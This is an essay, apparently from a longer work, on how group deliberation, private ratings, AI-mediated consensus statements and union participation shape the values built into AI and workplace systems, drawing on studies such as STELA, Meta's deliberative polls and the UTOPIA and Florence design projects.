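Until someone runs the missing comparison, the best guide is indirect evidence, which favours having people work separately first and then discuss what they found. When people work separately, they don't have to wait their turn to speak, and their first answers stay independent. Discussion can then combine facts known to different people.

Some projects already collect individual judgments before group discussion. For *HarmThoughts* (2026), a collection of AI reasoning labelled for harmful behaviour, eight people in two groups independently labelled 691 sentences, then reviewed their disagreements with the researchers and clarified the definitions. An AI model used the resulting examples to label 56,931 sentences, so a short discussion could affect many more judgments than the group had time to make.

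As with acting out work, it helps if members do different jobs, because they then have more to tell one another. Members need to record facts as well as verdicts, and the group should keep every failure that someone can confirm, even if only one member noticed it. *Judgment Sieve* suggests that the meeting should focus on the most disputed cases.

A union's investigation group might do better than the groups in these experiments. Students who meet once to choose an invented candidate have little at stake and little time to learn what the others know. The repair workers at Örebro had more than a year, and they could leave a meeting, check a fact in the workshop and come back. No experiment has tested whether more time and the chance to check facts solve the problem of unshared information. Workers who know one another well may also share more of the same blind spots.

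Eight staff members could each spend an hour testing the handover tool alone, writing down every fault they found and anything they knew about the patients that was missing from the notes. Someone would merge the lists and share the combined list before the meeting. The pharmacist would then read that the patient on warfarin had hardly eaten for two days, even if the night nurse had not thought it worth mentioning aloud.

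## Does deliberation change the values people state?

A developer can check whether a handover note left out a patient's poor appetite, but it is harder to say whether a group of nurses has reached a better view of what a note is for. Suppose eight nurses privately rate two kinds of note. Five prefer the shorter kind, and three prefer the kind that includes the patient's own account of the day. After an hour's discussion, all eight support the rule "Notes should be brief but respect the patient's voice."

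Some nurses may have changed their minds, perhaps because a colleague described a patient whose pain a short note had left out. Or they may all have kept their views and found reasons for them, which their ratings could not show. They may also have agreed on wording that each side interprets differently, so five still expect short notes and three still expect long ones. To tell these possibilities apart, a researcher would need each nurse's private ratings before and after the discussion, her reasons, and a test of how she applies the rule to real notes.

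### How STELA turned discussions into rules

*STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google DeepMind asked people from four communities in the United States which chatbot answers they found inappropriate. The 44 participants joined groups for women (12 people), Southeast Asians (12), African Americans (11) and Latinos (9). Each community had two 90-minute video sessions, with different people in each, between December 2022 and March 2023.

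Experts on hateful speech listed themes for each community, and one chatbot then tried to draw offensive answers on those themes from another. From hundreds of these conversations, the researchers picked six to ten per session that were neither harmless nor plainly toxic. Before each session, participants individually rated how appropriate the conversations were on a seven-point scale and could write down their reasons. A moderator then led a discussion of each conversation, after which participants rated it again without seeing one another's scores. In each community's first session, the moderator also asked which themes were missing, and the researchers used the answers to prepare the second.

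Two researchers, rather than the participants, wrote the rules. They took notes and separately turned objections and suggestions into provisional rules. For example, when someone said an answer "came off as judgmental and mean", the rule was that the chatbot should not be rude or judgemental towards the user. The researchers kept every rule either had found and merged similar ones, leaving 38. Four outside experts checked these against what participants had said.

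Bergman and colleagues then compared the 38 rules with rules that developers had written for three models: Anthropic's Claude (57 rules), DeepMind's Sparrow (23) and Meta's Llama 2 (11). They sorted all the rules into ten categories, sometimes placing one rule in several. These are the shares for seven of the categories:

| Category | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 | STELA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 30.5% | 37.5% | 73.3% | 10.6% |
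| Honest | 15.9% | 20.8% | 0% | 10.6% |
| Respects human rights | 11.0% | 0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| Impartial | 0% | 4.2% | 0% | 21.3% |
| Helpful | 4.9% | 16.7% | 6.7% | 19.1% |
| Humble | 4.9% | 4.2% | 0% | 12.8% |
| Factual | 2.4% | 8.3% | 6.7% | 10.6% |

Under the "humble" rules, the chatbot should not make assumptions about the user or sound too certain. In one conversation, a chatbot told a software engineer from rural Southeast Asia that five years of work had made them ineligible for a scholarship. A participant said it should have admitted that it could not judge and referred the user to someone who could. In another, a chatbot attributed the small number of African Americans in technology to their lack of access to computers and the internet. A participant called this "partly correct" because it ignored the poorer services that states give to black schools.

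The choice of conversations could explain some of the differences in the table. The researchers had removed the most toxic material, so participants had less reason to ask for rules against it. A conversation about a scholarship also wouldn't prompt anyone to propose a rule against AI systems seeking power, a topic Claude's list covered. A low share for harmlessness therefore doesn't show that these communities cared less about harm.

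STELA participants rated each conversation before and after discussing it, but the article does not report whether their ratings changed. It also does not compare the 38 rules with rules drawn from the reasons people had written beforehand, which would have shown which rules emerged only through discussion. STELA is good evidence that people from these communities have different priorities from developers, but it provides very little evidence about the effect of discussion.

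These were convened groups, and DeepMind had no obligation to use the rules. Bergman and colleagues call the process neither fully deliberative nor fully participatory because participants did not have to reach a consensus, propose rules or use the chatbot.

### Opinions before and after a deliberative poll

A deliberative poll measures change by having participants rate the same proposals from 0 to 10 before and after deliberation. Between the two ratings, they read balanced briefing materials, discuss the proposals in small groups and question a panel of experts. According to Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, James Fishkin of Stanford developed the method in the 1980s, and organisers have since used it more than 150 times in 50 countries.

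In October 2023, Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held such a poll on how chatbots should behave. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) covers 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and a control group of 1,108 people who only answered the two surveys. The control group matters because opinions can drift without discussion. American participants' support for letting chatbots use past conversations without telling the user fell by 0.97 points, but support in the control group also fell by nearly 0.4 points, so the event itself accounts for only about 0.6.

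Chang and colleagues made this adjustment for 36 ratings in each country. Changes in participants' opinions differed significantly from those in the control group on 11 ratings in Spain, eight in Germany, seven in Brazil and four in the United States. That is 30 of 144 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about seven. The event therefore changed some opinions but left most roughly where they were. The clearest pattern was that, in three of the four countries, participants turned against the secret use of past conversations and became more favourable to using them if users knew about it and could delete their history.

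Even these adjusted figures may partly reflect who took part. About 39% of the people invited to the discussions attended, whereas 74% of the control group completed the second survey. People who chose to spend a weekend discussing chatbots may already have been more willing to reconsider their views.

In a later poll, held in November 2025, Meta and Stanford asked 319 Americans about AI glasses, which can record what the wearer sees. Opposition to glasses that decide by themselves when to record rose from 54.7% to 72.7% after deliberation (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026). Support fell by only 2.2 points, while the share of people in the middle fell by 6.4 points and the share who had no opinion or did not answer fell by 9.4. Individuals may have moved in both directions, but the totals suggest that deliberation mostly helped undecided people form a view. The lab compared participants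 with a control group only before the event, so some of the change could have happened without deliberation.

Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, asked whether deliberation changes who agrees with whom or just moves everyone in the same direction. The support people expressed during a discussion strongly predicted how the group's opinion later shifted. This link was stronger when speakers justified their statements well, but the paper reports no such effect for new arguments. The findings are correlational, and speakers may have been voicing a change already under way. Still, the findings fit the idea that groups often take up a familiar value for better reasons instead of discovering a new one.

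Deliberation can also lead people to state conditions that a choice between two answers would not capture. In *People Shaping AI*, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab describes a forum in which 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user. Participants were wary of medical and financial uses but open to them with safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before an agent completes an action.

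### What small groups add to an average

Deliberative polls combine information, expert answers and discussion, so they cannot show what the discussion contributed. Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) isolated the effect of discussion better in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* by using questions with known answers.

In one study, 5,180 people at a live event answered eight questions, such as how tall the Eiffel Tower is. Everyone first answered alone, with 20 seconds per question. Groups of five then discussed four of the questions, with one minute per question to agree on an answer. Finally, everyone answered all eight again alone.

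The average of four groups' answers had about 49% less error than the average of 1,400 people's first answers. Answering a second time did not explain this, because averages for the four questions that nobody had discussed improved by less than 3%. The researchers also could not match the groups' accuracy with any of seven simple rules for combining the members' first answers, such as taking the median or following the most confident person. In a smaller laboratory experiment, participants said they had mainly shared arguments and reasoned together.

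Results were worse with only one or two groups. One group's answer was no better than the average of five separate answers, and two groups' answers were no better than the average of ten. Discussion made answers more similar within groups but more different between them. Averaging across groups then cancelled some of their separate errors. Taking one person's revised answer from each of several groups gave the best results.

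The height of the Eiffel Tower, however, does not depend on anyone's values. If the nurses on one ward come to favour brevity and those on another come to favour the patient's account, averaging their views does not bring the result closer to a known right answer. The experiment still gives a developer a reason to consult several separate groups. If they all reach the same view, their agreement is less likely to be due to one persuasive member, though a shared briefing could still explain it.

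### Wording that everyone can accept

AI models can now write a statement for a group to endorse, which makes agreement easier to reach but harder to interpret. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) recruited 3,211 people in the United Kingdom across training and testing. Participants in groups of four or five each wrote an opinion on a question, such as whether to raise taxes on the rich, but did not talk to one another.

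A language model turned the group's opinions into 16 possible statements. A reward model then predicted how much each member would agree with each statement, based on that member's written opinion, and the system chose the statement with the highest average. Participants preferred the best of these statements to the best opinion written by another member in 65% of comparisons. This was a fairly easy test for the AI, because members had written to express their own views, not to find a consensus. Members started on different sides in about half of the rounds, and in 40.8% of those rounds at least one AI statement got some agreement from everyone.

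Such agreement can conceal dissent, as an example about speed limits shows. Two people thought most limits were fine. The third wanted lower limits because fast driving wastes fuel, pollutes and kills. In its statement, the AI described the current limits as appropriate and recommended stricter enforcement and more education about fuel and pollution. It kept some of the third person's reasons but reversed the conclusion. Someone who cared mainly about pollution might accept this as a compromise, but a reader who saw only the statement would not know that anyone had wanted lower limits.

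Bakker and colleagues also secretly left some members' opinions out of the process. On a seven-point scale, those members agreed with the resulting statements 0.47 points less than the others did. The statements therefore reflected the particular group and were not bland sentences that anyone would accept. The researchers warn that people could present such a statement as unanimous and so misrepresent a minority. They measured whether people liked the statements, which does not show that anyone had changed position.

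In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler and colleagues (2024) tested a system called the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, with 5,734 participants. Small British groups considered subjects such as Brexit, immigration and universal childcare. Participants wrote opinions, the AI drafted a group statement, the participants criticised it, and the AI revised it. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators in 56% of cases, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*.

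Participants' own positions often moved closer together after AI-mediated discussions, but not after discussions without a mediator. The same pattern appeared in a citizens' assembly whose members reflected the country's population. These shifts are better evidence that people changed their minds than votes for a statement are. However, AI statements presented the majority's position better than human-written ones did and were no better at including the minority's. Some people may therefore have moved because they saw the majority's case more clearly or saw that they were outnumbered.

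### Do people need to talk?

Participants in the AI-mediated groups changed their views mainly by reading and writing, which suggests conversation may not be essential. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, tested what private thought contributes. They had 1,173 Americans read a short briefing on a policy, then randomly assigned each person to one of three seven-minute activities. Some talked with a chatbot that asked neutral questions about what they knew, what they assumed and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video. Everyone then discussed the policy by text in groups of three.

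People's positions on a seven-point scale changed by these average amounts, regardless of direction:

| Activity before discussion | During the activity | From start to finish |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from a chatbot | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Written reflection | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| Unrelated video | 0.24 | 0.79 |

The total change was about the same in all three conditions, but the chatbot made some of it happen before the group met. The direction was also similar. For example, people became more opposed to police use of live facial recognition whichever activity they had done. The AI model behind the chatbot also scored the discussions on qualities such as justification and respect, and gave higher scores to groups that had used the chatbot. The benefit appeared mainly in groups whose members disagreed at the start.

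Some of the change in scores was probably the same inconsistency that affects ordinary ratings. Among those who watched the video, 17.4% changed their score before any discussion, although they had learned nothing more about the policy. Writing alone also had a drawback, since it left people with slightly more extreme positions than the video did.

All three conditions ended with a discussion, so we don't know what views the chatbot users would have ended up with without the discussion. Li and colleagues cite a 2003 study of citizens' juries by Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer, in which jurors' attitudes changed more while they gathered information and reflected than during formal discussion. That supports giving people time to think privately, although the jurors may have read and thought harder because they expected to discuss the issue with one another.

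A meeting may be unnecessary if the aim is to learn people's reasons rather than change their minds. In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) drew principles from comments that individuals wrote about their ratings in HelpSteer2 and from general statements of values in PRISM. In one HelpSteer2 comparison, a user wrote nonsense words and both answers asked for clarification. The rater chose the longer answer, which might suggest a preference for detail, but explained in a written comment that the shorter one seemed dismissive because it had asked the user to rephrase "in English".

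People who explained a particular choice wrote mostly about direct and correct answers, while those asked what principles AI should follow more often mentioned fairness, tone and safety. Bell and colleagues point out that raters seldom comment on a danger the model already avoids. They combined both kinds of response into a constitution, a written set of principles for training or judging a model. Survey participants strongly preferred this constitution to one that an AI had inferred from choices alone.

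So a developer can recover many missing values by asking individuals broader questions. In Collective Constitutional AI, people proposed principles and voted on them without needing to meet. Discussion has a clearer advantage on factual questions, where Navajas and colleagues found that answering a second time without discussion barely improved people's answers. A fair test of whether discussion changes stated values would include people who received the same information and time to reflect but never met.

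### Better values, or only different ones

If the eight nurses rate notes differently after their discussion, the developer has two sets of preferences from the same people and must decide which should shape the tool.

Supporters of considered judgments would choose the values people state after deliberation. Cosmos Institute treats change in a deliberative poll as a benchmark because the process aims for balance, representation and productive disagreement. Preferences often depend on beliefs that may be false. A nurse might favour the shortest note because she assumes the tool flags whatever it leaves out. If she prefers a longer note once she learns that it doesn't, the new preference serves her aims better. Discussion can also remind her of people she didn't consider in her first rating, such as the colleague who takes over at night.

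Some judgments are more "considered" than others, though. In the poll on AI glasses, participants learned more about terminology than about how the systems work. The share who could correctly describe frontier AI (the most advanced systems) rose from 51.2% to 78.7%, while the share who knew what kind of data language models use rose only from 12.0% to 13.4%.

One argument for following unprompted preferences is that most people who will use the system will never attend a forum. If the developer follows a few hundred participants against the wishes of those users, it relies on a guess about what the users would think after a similar weekend of deliberation. Whoever chooses the proposals and writes the briefing can also influence the participants. Meta, which sells AI glasses, organised the poll about them, and 20% of participants agreed that the discussion platform sometimes tried to influence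 the group's opinions.

Discussion also favours views that people can put into words. A nurse may dislike a note because of tacit knowledge that she cannot defend to her colleagues, and a fluent colleague could talk her out of a sound judgment. Some people in Wu's experiment justified answers they had rejected, which shows that a good explanation may have little to do with the original choice. On this view, the nurse's first reaction to a real note is better evidence than her position at the end of a meeting.

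The two sides disagree mainly about what causes opinions to change. A nurse's later judgment deserves more weight if she changed her mind because a factual mistake was corrected, since she would not want the tool to rely on her error, and less if she changed it under pressure from colleagues. The ratings alone cannot separate these causes, so a developer could ask the nurses to rate new notes privately a month later, and check whether other groups with different briefings reach the same view. It could also ask each nurse which of ten new notes follow the agreed rule. If the original five approve only short notes and the original three only long ones, the rule has hidden their disagreement.

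A stable, well-informed view can still be wrong. Bergman and colleagues note that people's preferences are not always ethical, and their experts found some tension between community rules and human rights or legal standards. After careful discussion, the nurses could all agree on a format that saves them time but leaves out what patients most want the next shift to know. Anyone judging whether the nurses' new values are better would have to ask the patients too.

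Some choices need less deliberation than others. A nurse's first reaction is probably the best guide to which typeface she can read at three in the morning. Whether the tool may record conversations with a patient's family needs more deliberation, because it affects people outside the group and she may never have thought about it. The developer has reason to keep both sets of ratings for the length of the note. If five nurses again prefer the short version after a month of night shifts, they may have learned that it works better on the ward, or they may have forgotten the patient whose pain was left out of it.

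## Whose views can an organised group leave out?

Newspapers employed perforator typists, mostly women, to type articles into a computer while journalists still wrote on typewriters. The job would last only until the journalists had their own computers. UTOPIA designed its tools for the graphic workers who laid out the pages, and these workers also feared that computers would take their work.

In 1983, Gunnarson and Lodin argued that the typists could benefit from the new technology by taking over some of the graphic workers' traditional tasks. This would have given the typists a future, but it would have taken work from the graphic workers, the group UTOPIA was trying to protect. Bjerknes and Bratteteig found it hard to see any effect of the proposal in the work agreements the project approved.

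### Design for one craft

Bjerknes and Bratteteig accuse UTOPIA of supporting graphic workers at the expense of women and unskilled men. They start from the project's strategy of strengthening workers against employers through specialised tools that only skilled people could use and a union that controlled the knowledge behind them. Guilds protected their crafts in much the same way. If a layout tool requires a typographer's training, an employer will find it harder to bring in cheaper staff, but the tool also excludes typists who lack that training.

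One definition of a democratic process requires that everybody has a voice and that every voice has an effect. UTOPIA does not meet this definition, even though both the graphic workers and the newspapers' managers had a say.

An earlier example comes from the printing trade, which the researcher Cynthia Cockburn studied in the early 1980s. According to the summary in *Gender and Technology*, the compositors who set type were highly skilled, well organised and mostly male, and unskilled labourers could not enter their composing room. When computerised typesetting threatened their craft, the compositors allied with the unskilled workers' union to keep women out.

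This history does not show what UTOPIA's members intended, and Bjerknes and Bratteteig do not report what the typists wanted. The graphic workers had good reason to put their own jobs first. Lundin writes that many had already lost their jobs, and that in the United States and Britain the whole occupation was at risk. By 1990, one observer noted that far more graphic workers had kept their occupation in Sweden than in English-speaking countries. The project may therefore have met a real need while doing little for the typists.

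The graphic workers also argued with the journalists over who would lay out pages on the new equipment. In 1985 the project's magazine printed a picture of graphic designers, journalists and researchers in what Andersen translates as a "battle over the midfield". Journalists had joined some of the mock-up sessions, but acting out the future work together did not settle who would do it. Ehn feared that poor cooperation between the unions, rather than the technology or the newspapers' owners, might defeat the project.

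Ehn's answer to such conflicts is solidarity. One of his conditions for the method is that a local union's strategy rests on solidarity between all the groups of workers involved, across the usual divisions between jobs and between unions. He also maintains that UTOPIA found ways to organise newspaper work that harmed no professional group. But a union can support solidarity in general and still leave someone out, and the compositors' alliance was a form of solidarity between two groups of men. A better test is what an agreement gives the weaker group. For the typists, that could have meant training and a guaranteed share of the page make-up.

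### Several interests on one ward

The Florence project moved from printing to nursing partly because most nurses were women, unlike most workers in the earlier union projects. It still began with one profession. Bjerknes and Bratteteig, who ran it, later criticised their own "one-party perspective" because they had assumed that workers agreed among themselves. In the collective resource approach, researchers decide in advance that the two sides are workers and management. On the wards, however, workers were sometimes in conflict with each other, and some groups of workers sometimes wanted the same thing as the managers.

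Nurses could easily disagree about how long the handover note should be. Permanent nurses may prefer a short note because they already know most of the patients. An agency nurse who comes for a single night knows none of them and needs the full record. If the union's investigation group consists of eight permanent nurses, it could honestly report that "the nurses" want short notes.

One remedy is for each group to work out its own priorities before they all meet. *Design decisions and the sharing of power in PD* (Bratteteig and Wagner, 2014) describes how the Florence project did something similar with nurses and designers. Each side met separately and ranked the features it wanted, and then the two sides negotiated over their lists. The nurses' first choice was support for the meeting at which one shift reports to the next. The designers found this technically unexciting, but by then they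 knew enough about nursing to accept the nurses' reasons. If everyone had drawn up a single list together, the designers might have unintentionally steered it towards problems they found more interesting.

Permanent nurses, agency nurses, nursing assistants and physicians could do the same. Their lists would reveal conflicts before anyone had compromised, but would not make the groups equally powerful. A hospital is likely to take the physicians' list more seriously than the assistants', and every extra group needs time away from patients and probably its own expert.

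Good relations can also hide the problem. Bødker and colleagues recall a later project at a branch of Denmark's labour inspection service, where researchers worked with managers and ordinary staff. The researchers sometimes worked with one group while paying little attention to how it related to the rest of the organisation. They concluded that a friendly atmosphere can easily "seduce" people until real questions of power come up.

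### Pressure to agree

A member can attend every meeting and still keep an unpopular view to herself. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked students which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The answer was obvious, but the other people in the room were working for Asch and sometimes all gave the same wrong answer aloud. The 123 real participants followed them in about 37% of those trials. When one other person gave the right answer, participants were wrong about a quarter as often. They also conformed much less when they could write their answers privately.

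In a union, the pressure helps workers resist an employer who wants to speed up the work. Ehn draws on the Norwegian sociologist Sverre Lysgaard, who described how workers protect one another through shared norms about what makes a good workmate and what makes a "traitor". These norms could also silence a nurse who likes the handover tool, since praising it may look like taking management's side.

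Private ballots are the obvious safeguard, particularly if members vote before the discussion as well as after it. The group can also record minority views with their reasons, so that the negotiators know two of the eight members need longer notes. For a union, this record carries a risk that an ordinary discussion group doesn't face, because a union bargains better when it is united and an employer who sees the dissent may use it to divide the members. The union could keep the record internal until it has signed an agreement, but the dissenters would then have to trust the negotiators to consider their needs.

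Ballots are less useful against polarisation, in which people who already lean one way move further in that direction after talking to one another. In 2005, Reid Hastie, David Schkade and Cass Sunstein had about 60 people in Colorado discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions in ten groups, some in liberal Boulder and the others in conservative Colorado Springs. Most of the Boulder groups became more liberal, most of the Colorado Springs groups became more conservative, and views within each group became more alike. The same changes appeared in the opinions people gave anonymously afterwards, so they had not simply been hiding what they thought.

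A group of nurses who all distrust the tool may therefore distrust it more after four months of meetings. This may be justified if they have spent the time collecting its errors. If a second group that initially favoured the tool examined the same errors, its reaction would help to show whether the first group's distrust grew because of the evidence or because its members were meeting with people who agreed with them.

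### Who gets to speak

Speaking time is easier to measure than pressure. In *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012) studied 94 groups of five people. Each group had to choose a rule for redistributing income, and members knew the rule would affect their own pay from a later task. The researchers randomly varied the number of women in each group and whether it decided by majority vote or had to agree unanimously.

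In most of the mixed groups, women spoke for less than three quarters as long as men. The gap disappeared when a group with few women had to be unanimous and when a group with many women decided by majority. A likely reason is that the others had to take the women seriously in both cases, since one woman can block a unanimous decision and three women out of five can win a vote.

No single voting rule would therefore suit every union group. If one agency nurse sits with seven permanent colleagues, a unanimity rule may get her heard, but it also lets any of the eight delay a demand the others consider urgent. Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Goedert (2013) argue more generally that adding women to a group may not bring their concerns into the discussion unless the group's rules support it. A union that reserves a seat for an agency nurse would also have to consider how the group makes decisions.

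A facilitator might make a discussion more even, and an AI model can now do the job cheaply in any meeting held by text. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) tested AI facilitation in two studies with 879 people. Groups of three had three five-minute discussions, each about how to divide a budget among a different set of three charities. The money was real, $7,200 in total, and groups whose members agreed more had more influence over where it went. Each person proposed their own division before and after every discussion.

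The first study compared three AI models as facilitators. The second, with 675 people, compared two styles of facilitation with none. One facilitator summarised the discussion, and the other stepped in when it detected a problem, such as people agreeing without giving reasons. Neither significantly increased agreement, but the median score after discussion was already 91 out of 100 in the first round, which left little room for improvement.

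Participation was no more equal with a facilitator either. The researchers measured inequality by the variance in how many messages each member sent, which is zero when everyone sends the same number. It averaged 2.22 without a facilitator, 2.39 with the summariser and 2.14 with the other facilitator. These differences are well within the margin of error. People sent slightly fewer messages with a facilitator, 14 per discussion instead of 15.

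Participants nevertheless preferred the discussions with a facilitator, and many wrote that it had made the discussion more inclusive. They may have been right in a way that counting messages does not measure, since a facilitator that acknowledges a quiet member's idea can make her feel heard even if she writes no more. But the facilitators also affected the decisions. The share that went to the Global Fund for Women was 3.8 percentage points lower with the summariser and 5.5 points lower with the other facilitator than with none. The transcripts suggest that the facilitators gave unusual proposals more weight by repeating them. Parisi and colleagues treat this finding as exploratory.

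These were short chats between strangers, and the AI models date from 2025, so a newer AI facilitator might do better in a group that meets for months. Even so, a union should track who speaks and whose proposals are kept, as well as asking members whether they felt included.

### Answering to members, and to nobody else

Union members elect their representatives, including the data shop stewards in Norway, and can replace them, a safeguard that raters and convened groups lack. A graphic worker who thought that UTOPIA had neglected her could at least campaign against the officials who supported the project.

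Elections protect majorities better than minorities, and even a majority may feel unheard. Ehn writes that the distance between the shop floor and a union's central decisions can be huge. He traces the Swedish reforms of the 1970s to a strike by iron miners in the far north, who acted without their union's approval. Those reforms concerned democracy within the unions as well as in the workplace.

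People outside the union cannot vote. Bjerknes and Bratteteig point out that unions struggle to represent temporary and unemployed workers, and that treating organised employees as if they were all of labour ignores the differences between full-time, part-time and temporary contracts. An agency nurse, for example, may have to work under an agreement she had no part in making.

Customers are even further from union representation. Bjerknes and Bratteteig noted in 1995 that home shopping and new forms of banking were moving work from employees to customers. A bank clerk whose job disappears may have a union to negotiate for her, but customers who now do part of that job unpaid have none.

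Designers can involve such people without a union, though often only to a limited extent. Bratteteig and Wagner describe Sisom, a mobile system that lets seriously ill children report their symptoms before they see a doctor. Healthy schoolchildren stood in for the patients and supplied drawings, stories and everyday words for symptoms. The designers then chose among these ideas without the schoolchildren, using video recordings of the workshops. Children with cancer evaluated the system only when it was almost finished. It still let them describe their illness in their own terms and have this recorded, so people can benefit from a design process that largely left them out.

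In another project, IPCity, the participants were mainly urban planners, who doubted that ordinary citizens had much to contribute. The planners wanted the design tool to show buildings precisely and to scale. When citizens tried it in workshops, most saw no need for such precision at an early stage, which strengthened the designers' decision not to prioritise it. Despite their expertise, the planners had not known what other people needed from the tool.

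### When nurses and patients want different things

Suppose the company behind the handover tool adds a feature that records how long each patient waited for pain relief. Patients have good reason to want it, because the next shift would see who had been waiting and families could use the record to support a complaint. Nurses might see it as a way to time their work. If two nurses are looking after 30 patients, some patients will wait, and the hospital could blame the nurses for delays that its own staffing caused.

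The repair workers at Örebro demanded that nobody measure individuals' work, and a nurses' union could reasonably make the same demand here. If the union won, patients would lose a useful record without having taken part in the negotiations. If patients were instead asked to rate notes with and without the waiting times, the times would probably stay in, but the ratings would contain no information about staffing or discipline.

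Much of this conflict concerns how the hospital uses the record. The note could give the waiting time without naming a nurse, and the union could negotiate a ban on using the note to discipline nurses. Managers could see averages for the whole ward, which might help the union argue for more staff. The union may represent patients quite well on such matters, because patients also suffer when a ward has too few nurses.

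But leaving out nurses' names does little to hide who they are when only two are on duty. A patient whom one nurse repeatedly ignored also has a legitimate reason to want the name. An independent complaints office could hold the names and release them only for a serious complaint. A patients' association could also join the talks on this issue only, with its own adviser and the right to publish its objections. The union might reply that hospitals often invoke patients' interests when they want to overrule staff. The association would also miss some views, since the sickest patients are the least able to attend.

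### What separate ratings protect

When people rate separately, those with unpopular views don't face pressure to conform or have to compete for speaking time, but this helps them only if the developer recruits them. A developer who saw page make-up as the graphic workers' job would have had no more reason than UTOPIA to ask the typists. Even if agency nurses took part, averaging could hide their choices. An agency nurse would also never learn that others struggled with the short note, whereas in a meeting one ally might be enough for her to keep defending her view. She might not even need to win the vote, because her colleagues could keep the short note and agree to put the full record one tap away.

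A union could get some of both advantages by collecting private ratings before its first meeting and sorting them by job and type of contract. The permanent nurses would then see that agency staff disagreed with them without anyone saying so aloud. But if the ward has only one agency nurse, sorting would reveal her ratings, so the union would have to combine ratings from several wards before showing them to the group.

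## How much influence have unions gained over the systems in use?

Even a union that represents everyone on the ward can change a system only if the employer has to take its views into account. The UTOPIA project shows how hard this can be, because its members designed a system that a supplier built and a newspaper installed.

### What happened to UTOPIA's system

In 1982 Liber, the Swedish state-owned supplier, offered to try out many of UTOPIA's ideas in a $10 million project called TIPS, which combined text and pictures in one computer system. According to Kraft and Bansler, UTOPIA's members were supposed to help install the first system, recommend training and help decide how staff would divide the work.

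That first system went to Aftonbladet, a Swedish newspaper with ties to the Social Democratic Party, so the union might have expected a sympathetic employer. But management refused to cooperate, and the journalists' union opposed the experiment. Aftonbladet took the technology and dropped the new way of organising the work.

Accounts differ on how complete this technology was. Kraft and Bansler write that the newspaper "bought" it, which suggests a finished product. Bødker and colleagues, some of whom worked on UTOPIA, mention only a "pilot computer tool built and used at Aftonbladet". Liber never finished a commercial product, so Aftonbladet probably used an early version. Neither account specifies how many people used the system or how long they kept it.

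The goal of UTOPIA's 1980 research programme, quoted by Lundin, was for unions to draw up their own technology and training and take "sole responsibility" for introducing them locally. The project did not achieve this at even one newspaper. Its researchers called it a success as a "single demonstration example", and Bødker and colleagues count experience and methods as its main results. They write that the graphic workers came to understand the new technology at least as well as their employers did, and knew what to demand from it.

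That knowledge was expensive, and few local unions could have afforded a project like UTOPIA. Its main funder was the Swedish Centre for Working Life, a research institute that depended on a payroll tax on all employers.

### Did the approach change ordinary workplaces?

Kraft and Bansler concluded in 1992 that the collective resource approach had changed little in ordinary workplaces. They based this on their own research in Denmark and on several Danish studies, which together pointed to four main obstacles.

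The most basic obstacle to union influence was that local unions seldom had enough time or knowledge, and their officials treated technology as less important than their usual work. The effort often depended on one or two enthusiasts, so it had little lasting effect. Taking part must have been especially hard in small firms. Half of Denmark's 6,932 manufacturing firms had fewer than 20 employees in 1985, and an investigation group of eight would have taken up almost half the staff.

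Workers also became involved too late, after management had made the important decisions. Local unions struggled to find a clear point to present demands, because managers might choose a supplier, a budget and a work plan at different times. A review of four Danish cases found that unions mostly reacted to new systems by trying to stop or slow them. They worried mainly about job losses, which they could do little to prevent, and many felt powerless.

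The law gave unions little help. Under the Danish cooperation agreement, an employer had to tell employees about planned changes and listen to their response, but could then go ahead. Workers could call for outside mediation, but they were banned from striking during a contract, when most new systems arrived, so they had no strong way to put pressure on an employer.

National unions were the fourth obstacle. They already influenced employers informally through joint committees, and a local group that openly challenged management could damage this relationship. Many members also believed in cooperation and trusted their managers. When new technology arrived, some unions put more effort into recruiting members from rival unions than into influencing how employers would use it.

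Kyng (1994) answered the criticism in *Collective Resources Meets Puritanism*, where he argued that the approach had developed since its early years and that its researchers had always known its limits. As evidence, he quoted a 1987 text he had written with Ehn, in which they admitted that a local union "cannot really compete with management" in resources. Bansler and Kraft (1994) describe and dispute several of his points in *Privilege and Invisibility in the New Work Order*.

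Bansler and Kraft replied that the same text had just called the strategy "workable and most useful". They agreed that the approach had changed, but thought it had changed for the worse, because each generation of projects paid less attention to workers' power and more to design methods and cooperation between designers and users. They quoted a 1991 book co-edited by Kyng, which acknowledged that it had pushed questions of democracy aside to concentrate on cooperation. Its editors considered this cooperation a first step towards democracy at work. Bansler and Kraft called such cooperation "technocratic tinkering" if it left workers with no control over the pace of work or who would keep a job.

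They also admitted that they were wrong to write in 1992 that national unions and employers' organisations funded the early projects and then cut the money when the projects became a challenge. Governments had paid for the projects. Kyng had told Bansler in an earlier interview that a Danish public council was reluctant to fund one such project until the national union confederation unofficially warned that the council's membership would otherwise change. So national unions would sometimes use their political influence to get research funded, even if they avoided confronting employers over its results.

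Kraft and Bansler's evidence is stronger on how little the approach spread than on what it achieved where unions tried it. They had case studies but no count of how many workplaces had used investigation groups or changed a system as a result. Most of the studies were Danish, while Norway and Sweden had laws that gave unions additional rights. Still, Kyng himself conceded the shortage of resources, and the events at Aftonbladet fit the claim that employers could accept a new tool and reject the new organisation of work. Bødker concluded more hopefully that designers could still learn from the projects how to create good conditions for participation.

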